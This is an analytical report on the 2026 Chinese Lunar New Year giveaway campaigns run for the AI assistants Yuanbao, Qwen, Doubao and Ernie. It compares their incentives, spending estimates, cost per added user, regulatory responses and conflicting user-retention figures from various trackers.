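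The red packets, unlike the tea vouchers, promoted something more convenient than what people already had. A 28-year-old in Beijing told Girault in 2015 that sending money by phone avoided the fees and delays of a bank transfer. In 2026, people who wanted milk tea already had delivery apps that worked well. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* (2026) argues that only assistants that can get things done will keep their users once the cash stops. Those assistants probably have to handle tasks that people find tedious in existing apps, such as comparing prices across several shops or planning a trip.

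## How the 2026 campaigns recruited users

A chatbot works just as well when none of the user's friends have it, so the companies had to give people other reasons to pass it on. Tencent gave users who shared its app extra chances to win money, and Alibaba gave them more vouchers. ByteDance relied mainly on television, and Baidu promoted Ernie to people already using its search app.

All four campaigns also required people to use the assistant to get at least some of the rewards. growth_hacker, the columnist who reviewed a decade of Chinese subsidy campaigns, considers this a step forward from older red packets, which people only had to open.

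| Assistant | What people had to do | What they could get | How the offer spread | Habit it was meant to teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Open the app; complete AI tasks or invite friends for extra draws | A share of 1 billion yuan, up to 10,000 yuan each | Links and codes sent through WeChat | Including an AI in group chats |
| Qwen | Place an order in the chat | 25-yuan vouchers | Paid invitations and regional TV galas | Asking an AI to buy things |
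| Doubao | Make avatars and greetings, and enter draws during the gala | Up to 8,888 yuan in cash, or one of over 100,000 prizes | National television | Making pictures and messages with AI |
| Ernie | Use photo search and AI video, and collect cards | A share of 500 million yuan, up to 10,000 yuan each | Baidu's search app | Using AI while searching |

### Tencent's draws and group chats

Anyone who opened Yuanbao could claim a basic red packet. Users could earn more draws by completing tasks with the AI. Pekingnology's examples include checking a health rumour forwarded by an older relative and estimating the calories in a New Year feast. Users also earned a draw for each friend they invited who claimed a packet, according to Huang (2026) in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, a report for Wallstreetcn.

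Tencent combined the money with a new feature called Yuanbao Pai, a group chat that includes Yuanbao as a participant. Anyone in the group can ask it to settle an argument or plan a trip, and everyone sees the answer. Tencent was trying to make a chatbot more useful to people whose friends also use it. If a family got used to having Yuanbao in its group, one member couldn't easily replace it with Doubao.

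Users made 3.6 billion draws and completed more than 1 billion AI tasks over the holiday, Pekingnology reports. Even if Tencent paid out the whole billion yuan through the draws, people who invited friends got an average of only about 0.28 yuan (four US cents) per draw, with a very small chance of winning 10,000 yuan. If each task earned one draw, tasks accounted for less than a third of the total, and people got most of their draws in ways that taught them little about the AI.

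### WeChat blocks Yuanbao's links

The invitations spread so fast that they annoyed people. In *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations*, Ma Jinnan (2026) wrote that links to the giveaway had overrun many WeChat groups by 2 February, the campaign's second day. Ma worried that the money would attract people who "grab the red envelopes and leave". Huang describes links filling family and homeowners' groups, and says that some people left and others were thrown out.

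WeChat prohibits outside links that reward people for sharing them. An internal Tencent letter, which the news site The Paper reported on 2 February, argued that Yuanbao's campaign was different because users could get the basic packet without completing a task. They could, but they had to complete tasks to get extra draws, which were the reason to keep sharing.

WeChat rejected the argument two days later, the first day users could withdraw their winnings. It said it had received complaints that the campaign induced people to send links to groups repeatedly, "disrupting the platform's ecological order". WeChat stopped opening Yuanbao's links, so users had to copy them into a browser to get the money. Yuanbao said it was urgently changing how sharing worked, and soon replaced the links with "passwords", short pieces of text that people could still send through WeChat.

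The block probably cost Yuanbao some users, since every additional step puts people off. But it came after three days of unrestricted sharing, and Yuanbao reached its highest user numbers later in the holiday, so Huang's description of the block as a heavy blow to the campaign looks too strong in hindsight.

WeChat also restricted Alibaba's assistant, Qwen. Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall* reports that WeChat blocked Qwen's links and later stopped people from copying its sharing codes in chats. Tencent said it applied the rules equally, but Pekingnology describes Yuanbao's codes as getting past WeChat's controls, which suggests otherwise. Qwen's much larger reward for invitations may have led to more sharing and more complaints, which would be a fair reason to act. But Tencent owned both WeChat and Yuanbao, so Alibaba had to depend on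 a rival's judgement about what counted as spam.

### Alibaba's vouchers

Alibaba paid far more per invitation. Anyone who updated the Qwen app got a 25-yuan voucher with no minimum spend, enough for a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, according to The Information. Each successful invitation then gave both the sender and the newcomer another voucher. One person could collect up to 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan in total. The sender's voucher for a successful Qwen invitation was worth about 90 times the average Yuanbao draw.

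People who run referral schemes have to worry about fake accounts. In December 2020, growth_hacker recalls, Google Pay in the United States offered $21 to both the inviter and the new user, for up to ten friends. Members of Chinese WeChat groups in Silicon Valley began trading invitations and offering strangers part of the reward. Within days, Google cut the limit to three friends and required each new user to pay someone at least $10 before either person received the reward.

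Alibaba allowed twice as many invitations as Google had at first, but it set a condition like the one Google added later. People could use the vouchers only by ordering in Qwen's chat, so someone who created a fake account could get a free drink but no cash.

Wu Jia said first-day orders were 15 times what Alibaba had expected, which helps explain why the app failed. Alibaba initially offered the vouchers until 12 February, then extended the campaign to 17 February. It let people use the vouchers until 28 February, then extended that deadline to 3 March. It also let them spend the vouchers on groceries from Freshippo and Tmall Supermarket.

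Nearly half of the AI orders came from county-level towns, according to Caixin Global. This fits the aim of reaching people outside the big cities, though some of those customers were presumably city workers home for the holiday.

Alibaba also sponsored the regional galas of Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, and wrote Qwen into the shows. Qwen ordered a takeaway in a sketch, assisted a magician and took part in a comic dialogue. The sketch was the most useful advertising, because it showed viewers the one thing the vouchers would pay for.

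### ByteDance on television

Doubao already had more regular users than its rivals, so ByteDance had less need to pay for invitations. It promoted the assistant to the whole gala audience instead. That evening, viewers could use Doubao to turn a photo into a festive avatar or make a short greeting video, then enter draws for cash and prizes. Doubao's speech recognition also supplied translations of song lyrics during the show, and ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 helped produce the stage visuals.

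Some of the prizes also advertised Doubao. Caixin Global reports that Doubao's model provides the Unitree robots' voices and powers the assistants in the cars, an Audi and a Mercedes-Benz. The winner of the Mercedes got use of the car, not ownership.

ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao that day. Users made more than 50 million avatars and 100 million greetings, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). These made up only about 8 percent of the interactions, so most were for something else, such as entering draws or asking ordinary questions. Making a greeting is a good introduction for someone who has never used an AI, because they can send the result to their family at once, but most people need New Year greetings only once a year.

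Television may have helped Doubao attract older users. Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), which calls Doubao "tofu buns", finds that an unusually large share of Doubao's users were over 50. A large proportion of Qwen's users were aged 24 to 30, and nearly half of Yuanbao's were 31 to 40. These figures cover all of each app's users, not just new ones, so Doubao could already have had its older users before the gala.

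### Baidu inside its search app

Baidu spread its campaign over more than six weeks and spent the least of the three companies that announced a sum. Users collected cards by interacting with the AI, guessed passwords hidden in pictures, and tried photo search and AI video for a chance at cash. They did this in the Baidu app, which most of them already had, so Baidu didn't need to persuade them to install anything. But the campaign also gave them no new place to go when they wanted to use an AI.

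Baidu said on 10 February that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since the campaign began, with image generation up 50-fold and video generation up 40-fold. Baidu was paying people to use those kinds of features, so increases were to be expected while the payments lasted. Morgan Stanley found that Ernie peaked at 826,000 daily users, far below the other three. That number presumably covers Ernie's separate app, which the campaign wasn't mainly promoting.

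### How much the companies spent

The 4.5 billion yuan in announced budgets excludes ByteDance. Morgan Stanley and DataEye, a Chinese research firm whose figures Diandian reports, both estimate that actual spending was much higher.

| Company | Announced (billion yuan) | Morgan Stanley | DataEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 3 | More than 5 | 6 |
| ByteDance | No sum | More than 1.5 | 1.5–2 |
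| Baidu | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not included |
| Total | 4.5 | More than 8 | More than 10 |

The parts of DataEye's estimate add up to between 8.5 and 9 billion yuan, which doesn't match its stated total. So the two estimates are closer than they appear from the totals, and differ mostly in their figures for Alibaba.

Morgan Stanley estimated Alibaba's spending by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which gives 5 billion yuan, and assumed that marketing was extra. This assumes that every order used a full voucher and that Alibaba paid for all of it, and both assumptions probably make the figure too high. The voucher had no minimum spend, and plenty of milk tea costs less than 25 yuan. If the average discount was 15 yuan, the orders cost Alibaba 3 billion yuan, which matches its announced budget. Some customers must also have ordered again after using up their vouchers, and shops may have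 paid for part of the discount. However, Alibaba probably spent more than the 3 billion it announced, because first-day orders far exceeded its plans and it then extended the campaign several times.

The estimate for ByteDance looks weaker still. If 100,000 prizes were worth 1.5 billion yuan, the average prize was worth 15,000 yuan. Robots and cars cost that much or more, but the prizes also included smart speakers, and a few very expensive items can't raise the average of 100,000 prizes by much. Manufacturers may also have given ByteDance a discount for appearing in the country's most watched programme. But Morgan Stanley's figure covers only the prizes, and ByteDance also had to pay for the cash packets and its role in the gala.

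Company accounts are consistent with large campaigns but don't show how much the companies spent on them. Alibaba reported a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan for the quarter to March, against an inflow of 3.7 billion a year earlier. It named Qwen's user acquisition, fast delivery and cloud infrastructure as the main reasons. Its sales and marketing costs rose by 17.2 billion yuan to 53.4 billion, mainly because of fast delivery and Qwen, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*. That increase could include either 3 billion or 6 billion yuan for Qwen.

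Tencent's marketing costs rose by about 3.5 billion yuan, or 44 percent, to 11.3 billion yuan in the same quarter. Longport attributes the increase mostly to AI apps and new games, so Tencent could easily have spent more on Yuanbao than the 1 billion yuan it gave away. Neither estimate includes advertising for Yuanbao.

### The cost of each added daily user

A rough way to compare the campaigns is to divide what each company spent by the increase in its daily users from before the campaign to the busiest day. Morgan Stanley's user figures, reported by Wallstreetcn, give about 30 yuan per added daily user for Yuanbao and 88 yuan for Qwen. Other published figures give considerably different results.

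| Assistant | Cost counted | Added daily users | Cost per added user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million (Morgan Stanley) | 30 yuan |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 43 million (Tencent's own peak) | 23 yuan |
| Qwen | 5 billion yuan | 56.5 million (Morgan Stanley) | 88 yuan |
| Qwen | 3 billion yuan, as announced | 56.5 million | 53 yuan |
| Qwen | 6 billion yuan, DataEye | 56.5 million | 106 yuan |
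| Qwen | 5 billion yuan | 66.5 million (QuestMobile) | 75 yuan |
| Doubao | 1.5 billion yuan, prizes only | 60.5 million (Morgan Stanley) | 25 yuan |

The last Qwen row differs because QuestMobile, as growth_hacker cites it, counted 7 million daily users before the campaign, while Morgan Stanley counted 17 million. Both put the peak at 73.5 million. The Doubao row omits too many costs to show that ByteDance got the best value. No sensible calculation is possible for Baidu, because it spent its money on people who were already using its search app.

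Each Qwen user appears to have cost much more to recruit than each Yuanbao user, whichever figures one uses, partly because 25 yuan of tea costs more than a few coins. But some of the vouchers will also have helped Alibaba's delivery business take orders from Meituan. growth_hacker cites analysts at JPMorgan and Morningstar who estimated that each extra percentage point of the food delivery market cost 8 to 9 billion yuan, and that the gains disappeared once the subsidies stopped. Alibaba could reasonably count some of the 5 billion yuan as delivery spending, which would lower the cost of each Qwen user.

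Qwen peaked on 7 February, the second day of the campaign, but the 5 billion yuan covers orders from the whole holiday. At the average pace of the first six days, Qwen would have taken about 40 million orders by the end of the second day. The vouchers for those orders would have cost about 1 billion yuan, or 18 yuan for each added user. Alibaba spent most of the rest after the peak, on later arrivals and existing users.

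Counting users on a single peak day also makes every campaign look more successful, because that is when people had most reason to open the app. Someone who collected a voucher on 7 February and deleted Qwen on 8 February counts as much as someone who still uses it. According to growth_hacker, Qwen soon fell back to around 40 million daily users. Dividing the same 5 billion yuan by Qwen's remaining gain in daily users gives between 150 and 220 yuan per user, depending on the starting figure. Yuanbao's figure of 30 yuan is even less informative, because Morgan Stanley found that the app lost almost all of its new daily users. By September its monthly users had fallen from 114 million to 37.3 million, according to *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology column 竞合人工智能.

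As in the earlier red-packet campaigns, the peak includes people who would have come without the money. growth_hacker divides potential subsidy recipients into those who would come anyway, those who come only if paid, those who won't come at all, and those whom the offer drives away. A company benefits only from paying people who come because of the payment, but it usually pays everyone who comes. Pan Helin, an economist the columnist cites, thinks red packets work best on people who have never used an AI and do little for those who already have. If so, Doubao probably wasted more of its cash than the others, since it started with by far the most users. A campaign can also drive people away, as when people left WeChat groups to escape Yuanbao's links.

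The three assistants' user gains can't be added together, because someone who collected cash from Yuanbao, tea from Qwen and a chance to win a robot from Doubao would count as a new user of all three.

These costs affect whether an assistant can ever earn back what its owner spent on recruiting users. The hypothetical user in the earlier break-even example brought in 2.36 yuan a month after computing costs. At that rate, it would take about 13 months to recover an acquisition cost of 30 yuan and more than three years to recover one of 88 yuan.

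### What the regulators did

China's market regulator summoned seven platform companies on Friday 13 February and announced it the next day: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Instant Commerce. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, pricing, consumer protection and e-commerce, and to run more orderly promotions. It also told them to end "involution", the usual Chinese term for competition so intense that it exhausts everyone and improves nothing.

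The regulator was probably worried about subsidies in general, though the timing suggests a link to the AI giveaways and all four companies behind them attended the meeting. JD.com and Meituan also attended, although neither was running one of the four campaigns, and the regulator had already warned both about food delivery in 2025. Alibaba's free tea was both an AI promotion and a delivery subsidy. *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) describes the meeting as the third such intervention in a year and the broadest. *China regulatory update* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, lists the meeting under a heading about AI red packets but says only that it "may have been related" to them.

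On 14 February the regulator also released guidelines on eight kinds of monopoly risk, including prices below cost and deals that force merchants to choose one platform. Qwen's vouchers for free tea looked like pricing below cost, but China's antimonopoly law forbids that only when a company dominates its market, and Qwen was a challenger.

The campaigns continued after the warning. Alibaba later extended its vouchers again, to 3 March, and Baidu kept giving away cash until 12 March, as planned.

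Officials kept up the pressure on other kinds of subsidy. In March, Beijing's city regulator summoned travel and local-service platforms, including Alibaba's Fliggy, and urged them to compete on innovation and quality instead of price. Caixin Global's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) traces the policy to a July 2024 call by the Communist Party's Politburo, before the AI giveaways. The largest penalty in CMS's list for 2026 is a 3.6 billion yuan fine imposed on seven e-commerce platforms in April for food safety failures. The list includes no penalties for AI red-packet campaigns.

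In June the Beijing regulator called in Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu before the "618" shopping festival. Its complaints were about shopping promotions, not AI assistants, but one finding is a good reason to be cautious about advertised budgets. As 沈 and 吴 (2026) report in *北京市市场监督管理局约谈5家电商平台*, Taobao had widely advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" for the festival. The regulator found that this was the name of a long-running promotion, not the amount Taobao was spending on the event. Taobao repeatedly refused to disclose its actual spending or how much of the discount merchants were paying for. Pinduoduo and JD.com couldn't document their own subsidies either.

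## How many users came and how many stayed after the holiday

The user numbers are almost as uncertain as the budgets. Alibaba published no daily count for Qwen, and ByteDance announced the number of interactions with Doubao, not the number of users. Most of the available counts are estimates by research firms. The firms agree that Doubao came first over the holiday but disagree on whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second, and one firm's estimate of Qwen's peak is more than twice another's.

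### The two main trackers

Morgan Stanley's review of the campaigns used QuestMobile data. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* gives the same QuestMobile peaks. The other main source is AICPB.com, a website that tracks AI products. Pan and Goh reported its holiday figures for Reuters on 25 February. The table shows daily users in millions.

| Assistant | QuestMobile, before | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
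|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 (10 February) | 144.5 (16 February) | about 25 | over 100 (16 February) |
| Qwen | 7 or 17, depending on the report | 73.5 (7 February) | under 10 | 30 (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | 7 (January) | 40.5 (16 February) | 20 | 50 (16 February) |

Research firms can't see Tencent's or Alibaba's own records, so they typically observe a sample of phones and scale up. Their estimates depend on whose phones are in the sample. This is difficult in China because Android users there get their apps from many stores, not from Google's. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* notes that the research firm Sensor Tower leaves those stores out of its annual report on app use, so the report doesn't reflect China.

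The count also depends on which kinds of use are included. TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reports that QuestMobile measures AI apps separately from AI features inside other apps and from assistants that phone makers build in. According to Michigan Public, people can also message Doubao inside Douyin and use Yuanbao inside WeChat, so a count of the separate apps would miss anyone who used the assistants only that way. Pan and Goh call AICPB's data a "private survey" and don't explain its method, so it is unclear whether the data includes these users.

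### Who came second

Tencent announced on 18 February that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users. A week later, AICPB published the same number as Yuanbao's peak. AICPB may have reached that number independently or adjusted its estimate to fit the announcement.

QuestMobile probably counted users more narrowly than Tencent did. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), a summary of Morgan Stanley's review, puts Yuanbao's peak weekly users at 56 million. If Tencent had counted the same people, about nine in ten of that week's users would have opened Yuanbao on the same day. It seems more likely that Tencent included people who used Yuanbao outside the Yuanbao app.

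The trackers disagree even more about Qwen, but Alibaba's order figures allow a rough check. Qwen took about 20 million orders a day in the first six days of the campaign. QuestMobile counted 19.7 million people taking part in the promotion on 7 February, 27 percent of Qwen's users that day, which fits the orders well. AICPB's highest daily count of Qwen users is 30 million, on 16 February, after the busiest days for orders. If AICPB was right, Qwen received at least two orders a day for every three people who opened it. That is possible, since one person could hold several vouchers, but QuestMobile's figure is easier to believe.

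A third tracker, MoonFox, also ranked Yuanbao second, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). Nikkei Asia describes this as a race for new users and gives no user counts for the three apps, so MoonFox may have ranked the apps by something other than peak daily use.

Qwen is still the more likely runner-up. It was well ahead of Yuanbao over longer periods as well, at least in QuestMobile's data. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report for the investment bank Nomura, gives Qwen 38 million daily users for February as a whole and Yuanbao 17.2 million. In Yuanbao's best week, 16 to 22 February, 127 million people opened Qwen at least once, more than twice as many as opened Yuanbao. On Qwen's best day, 7 February, it came within about 5 million users of the leader, Doubao, which had 78.7 million, according to Caixin Global.

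### How the starting figures change the growth rates

Reports that use QuestMobile's data disagree about how many users Qwen started with. Pekingnology cites a Reuters report that Qwen went from 7 million to 58 million daily users on 6 February. Wallstreetcn's summaries of Morgan Stanley's review put the starting figure at 17 million a day. But the fuller summary also gives 17 million as Qwen's average number of weekly users since the start of the year. The daily and weekly figures could be equal only if nearly all weekly users opened Qwen every day, so someone probably mistook the weekly figure for a daily one. Shi and Guo's figure for January, 5.7 million a day, also supports the lower number.

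| Assistant | Starting point (million) | Peak (million) | Peak divided by starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, QuestMobile | 7 | 73.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, Morgan Stanley's starting point | 17 | 73.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen, AICPB | under 10 | 30 | more than 3 |
| Yuanbao, QuestMobile | 7 | 40.5 | 5.8 |
| Yuanbao, AICPB | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Doubao, QuestMobile | 84 | 144.5 | 1.7 |
| Doubao, AICPB | about 25 | over 100 | about 4 |

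Doubao grew the slowest of the three according to QuestMobile, which is unsurprising for an app that was already so large. According to AICPB, it grew faster than Yuanbao and perhaps Qwen. Qwen added the most daily users if it started at 7 million, but Doubao added the most if Qwen started at 17 million.

AICPB's starting figure for Doubao, 25 million daily users, seems too low. Pekingnology puts Doubao at around 155 million weekly users in late 2025, so the average weekly user would have opened it on just over one day a week, which is very infrequent for the country's most popular chatbot. The weekly figure may come from QuestMobile, in which case it isn't independent evidence. AICPB's peak is more plausible, since Diandian, which runs its own tracker, also found that Doubao reached 100 million daily users on New Year's Eve.

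Growth rates can differ even more when a tracker covers only some phones. Diandian's *The AI search index has reached a new high* (2026) reports that Qwen's downloads from Apple's App Store rose by 36 percent in February and its user activity by 59 percent. Reuters' *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (2026) cites AICPB figures showing that Qwen's monthly users rose more than sixfold, from 31.05 million in January to 203 million in February. Alibaba's vouchers attracted many people outside the big cities, where iPhones are probably less common, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Diandian's "activity" is therefore presumably not a count of users.

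### What the companies announced

Alibaba announced in January that Qwen had passed 100 million monthly users, and Asia Society used that figure when it compared the apps before the holiday. The figure is more than three times AICPB's number for January, possibly because Alibaba included people who used Qwen on a computer. If Alibaba's January figure and AICPB's February figure are both right, the campaign roughly doubled Qwen's monthly audience rather than increasing it sixfold.

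Baidu announced that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled. Four times the 202 million it had reported for December would be 808 million, well above the number of people who used the whole Baidu app that month. Baidu must have started from a much lower number or counted something else.

QuestMobile's data show far less growth than a quadrupling. Ernie's separate app peaked at 3.4 million weekly users, 55 percent above its average for the year so far. It lost 27 percent of them the following week. The Baidu app, where most of the campaign took place, lost users week after week despite the giveaway.

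Tencent reported 114 million monthly users alongside its 50 million daily users. In its annual results on 18 March, it said only that Yuanbao had more than 100 million monthly users, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent's research and development investment reached a record high* (2026). A monthly total can stay high after a giveaway because it includes people who collected one red packet and never returned. The summary of that day's earnings call in Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026) contains no new daily figure. Managers said they were working on Yuanbao's product-market fit, meaning an app that people want to use for its own sake, and that Yuanbao would improve a great deal once it had Tencent's next model.

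### Time spent in the apps

Morgan Stanley ranked the assistants using QuestMobile's data. Doubao led in traffic and time per user, and Qwen led in user retention.

| Measure | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak daily users | 144.5 million | 73.5 million | 40.5 million |
| Daily minutes per user, before | 10.2 | 6.3 | about 9.6 |
| Daily minutes per user, during | 8.7 | 3 | about 6.5 |
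| Change in minutes | −15% | −51% | −32% |
| Daily users after the peak | Above the earlier level | Well above the earlier level, with vouchers still valid | Almost back to the earlier level |

Yuanbao's earlier figure of 9.6 minutes is calculated from its 32 percent fall. The two apps' percentages are not quite comparable, because Yuanbao's uses a three-week average, while Qwen's compares its normal level with its worst week. Qwen users spent 7 minutes a day in the first week of February, then 5, then 3. Averaged over the same three weeks, Qwen's fall would be only about 21 percent, smaller than Yuanbao's. But including the first week makes Qwen look better, since its vouchers started only on the fifth day of that week. Averaged over the other two weeks, its fall was about 37 percent. So Qwen users clearly spent less time in the app, but whether it did much worse than Yuanbao depends heavily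 on the choice of weeks.

The average can also fall without existing users losing interest. If Qwen's 7 million regular users kept spending 6.3 minutes a day and 30 million newcomers spent just over 2 minutes each, the average would drop to 3 minutes.

Qwen certainly drew many casual visitors. QuestMobile counted almost 54 million people who opened the app on 7 February without taking part in the promotion, compared with its usual total of about 7 million users a day. Some of them had probably come for the tea and either given up when the app was overloaded or decided to wait.

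Time spent is also an odd way to judge an app for buying things. Someone who orders a cup of tea through Qwen in three minutes has been served better than someone who needs ten. Morgan Stanley is probably right that many people came only to redeem a voucher, but it's impossible to tell from the minutes alone whether a customer will never return or simply found ordering easy. For Doubao, which people use more for conversation, a fall from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes during such a large influx of users is a good result.

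### Retention and total users

Retention is the share of new users who still use an app after a set time. For example, a company might take the people who installed the app on 7 February and check how many opened it 30 days later. It can count only those who opened it on the thirtieth day, or anyone who opened it during the surrounding week, which gives a higher number.

A fall in total daily users does not show how many newcomers stayed. If an app with 10 million daily users jumps to 40 million during a giveaway and drops to 16 million a month later, its total has fallen by 60 percent. If all the old users are still there and nobody has joined since the giveaway, 6 million of the 30 million newcomers remain, or 20 percent. But if 3 million of the 16 million joined after the giveaway, only 10 percent of the people it attracted are left.

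Morgan Stanley concluded that the holiday had won Doubao lasting users, because its daily user total settled above the earlier level. But Diandian found that Doubao's downloads kept climbing after New Year's Eve, and attributed this largely to Seedance 2.0, the popular video model ByteDance had released on 12 February. Some of Doubao's users in early March had therefore arrived after the gala, and they may have replaced viewers who came for the prizes and left. Diandian also tracked how many people kept the apps they had installed over the holiday, and took the results as evidence that better technology attracts users.

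The evidence is clearer for Yuanbao. If its daily total is almost back where it started, few of the newcomers can still be opening the app every day, unless many old users left at the same time. AICPB also found that Yuanbao fell the most sharply of the three. Some newcomers may still have opened it about once a week, which a daily count would mostly miss.

### Qwen after the vouchers

By 21 February Qwen still had 22 million daily users in AICPB's data, or 73 percent of its peak. AICPB called this the strongest retention of the three and credited Qwen's focus on "practical, everyday use cases". But the official holiday didn't end until 23 February. More importantly, people could still spend their vouchers, which Alibaba kept extending, eventually to 3 March. A daily count doesn't distinguish people who opened Qwen to get a free coffee from people who had grown used to shopping with it.

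Morgan Stanley acknowledged that the extensions were partly holding up Qwen's numbers. Wallstreetcn published both summaries of the bank's review on the day the vouchers expired, so the bank could not have known what happened next.

There is little evidence from later in March. Michigan Public, citing online news reports, wrote at the end of the month that daily use had dropped since the holiday, but gave no figures. The consultancy Sinolytics uses QuestMobile's data for March, a month that fell almost entirely after the vouchers ended. In that data, Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the second-largest AI app, and Qwen's monthly users had grown faster since January than any other app's. Qwen therefore did better than Yuanbao on growth, but its March total includes everyone who opened the app in the first three days of the month to use up a voucher.

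Later figures strongly suggest that Qwen kept a much larger audience after the free tea promotion. QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users by May, well above even Alibaba's own figure for January. Monthly totals can't show whether these were the same people who came during the promotion, or how many of them bought anything.

### The claim that only 12 to 13 percent stayed

Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* reports much worse retention, with more than 80 percent of users leaving the apps once the rewards ended and an estimated 30-day retention rate of only about 12 to 13 percent. Chinascope attributes this to "industry data" without naming a research firm, and doesn't say whether the figure is for one app or an average of several. It cites an Epoch Times article of 28 February as its source.

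The date is too early for the rate to have been measured. Tencent's campaign was the earliest of the three, and even people who joined Yuanbao on the campaign's first day, 1 February, did not reach their thirtieth day until 3 March. Someone may have projected the rate from the first week or two, which would fit the word "estimated", but Chinascope gives no calculation. It also says the three companies spent "tens of billions of yuan", far more than the 8 to 10 billion that Morgan Stanley and DataEye estimated.

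Similar numbers were already circulating as forecasts. On 14 February, two days before Doubao and Yuanbao peaked, Deep News' *Lunar New Year Red Packets Exceed 8 Billion* cited experts who said that when users come only for red packets, apps typically keep fewer than 20 percent of them after seven days and might keep under 5 percent after 30. This rule of thumb may be the source of the idea of an 80 percent loss, but it doesn't explain the 12 to 13 percent figure. There is no good reason to cite that figure as a finding about the 2026 campaigns.

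*New data shows losing 80% of mobile users is normal*, by Andrew Chen, is based on anonymised data from more than 125 million phones. By that standard, a giveaway that kept one newcomer in eight might have done no worse than an ordinary app with no giveaway. The cost would still be a problem, because the company would also have paid for the seven who left.

### Growth without the subsidies

As with the earlier red-packet campaigns, these figures can't show how many users the assistants would have gained anyway. Doubao was already growing. Shi and Guo's figures imply about 74.5 million daily users in January, and QuestMobile counted 84 million on 10 February, three days before ByteDance's cash draws began. The draws therefore didn't bring in those 9.5 million users, though other advertising may have. Qwen was less than three months old when its vouchers appeared, and new apps often grow quickly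 for a while. Alibaba also released a new model, Qwen 3.5, on New Year's Eve.

DeepSeek and Kimi, an assistant from the startup Moonshot AI, ran no giveaways on this scale, so they give some idea of what effect the holiday alone might have had. Both slipped slightly in February on Diandian's popularity index, by 1.2 and 1.8 percent, while Qwen and Yuanbao rose by 8.1 and 7.1 percent. That makes it unlikely that people simply used more chatbots of every kind because they had time off. The comparison is imperfect because the giveaways may have drawn people away from DeepSeek and Kimi, and DeepSeek disappointed people who were expecting a new model. Even so, Qwen's daily users rose about tenfold within two days of the first vouchers, and nothing else that week could plausibly have caused it. It is not known how many of the people still using Qwen in March would have found it without the vouchers.

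The counts also don't measure which assistant people turned to first, which would make it a gateway. Someone who asked Doubao questions all day and opened Qwen once for a discount counted as a daily user of both.

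## Whether the holiday decided the contest and agents became daily tools

The analyst whom Semafor quoted was claiming that a company that lost the 2026 holiday might never recover, just as Japan never regained the initiative at sea after American aircraft sank four of its carriers off the Pacific atoll of Midway in June 1942.

Japan couldn't recover largely because it built new carriers far more slowly than the United States did, but a chatbot can replace lost users more easily. Doubao, which came first in the 2026 holiday, had lost the previous one. It had been China's most popular chatbot before DeepSeek took the lead in early 2025. By September 2025 Doubao was back in front with 172 million monthly users, according to the news site Parameter.

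### What could make a loss permanent

A market tends to settle on one winner when each new user makes the product more useful to the others, when switching is hard, and when people see little reason to use two products at once. A new chatbot user does little for the others. Tencent tried to change that by putting Yuanbao into group chats, but Yuanbao still lost most of its holiday audience. Merchants could create a weaker effect, because they have the most reason to connect to the assistant with the most customers, and their services would then attract more customers to it, although a merchant can connect to several assistants.

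Stored personal history is a better candidate. An assistant that remembers someone's allergies and budget can choose for them more reliably, and a new one would have to learn these again. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) summarises QuestMobile's third-quarter report, which argues that habitual use creates irreversible switching costs. The report bases this on the time people spent in AI-native apps, meaning separate apps built around AI. Users averaged 173.5 minutes in September, 44 percent more than a year earlier. That shows people find the apps useful, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to leave. Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win* cites QuestMobile data showing that about 40 percent of the people who left DeepSeek went to Doubao, which means many users have already switched assistants.

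New users aren't locked in. *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？*, a column by 象先志 (2026), cites monthly reports by 量子位智库, the research arm of a Chinese technology news site, on the share of people who return three days after installing an app. Doubao's share was 30.9 percent in March and about 28.6 percent in September, while Qwen's was 28 percent and then about 27.2 percent. Doubao is therefore hardly better than Qwen at keeping new users, and any attachment to either app must develop later.

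Being the default on a phone gives an assistant a large audience. Phone makers' AI products had 783 million monthly users in September, against 546 million for AI-native apps. But QuestMobile concludes that people haven't formed the habit of turning to the phone's assistant when they need something. It sees more promise in features that offer suggestions unprompted, such as Oppo's, whose audience grew 140 percent in a year to 115 million, though people count as users of such features if they see a suggestion without having asked for anything.

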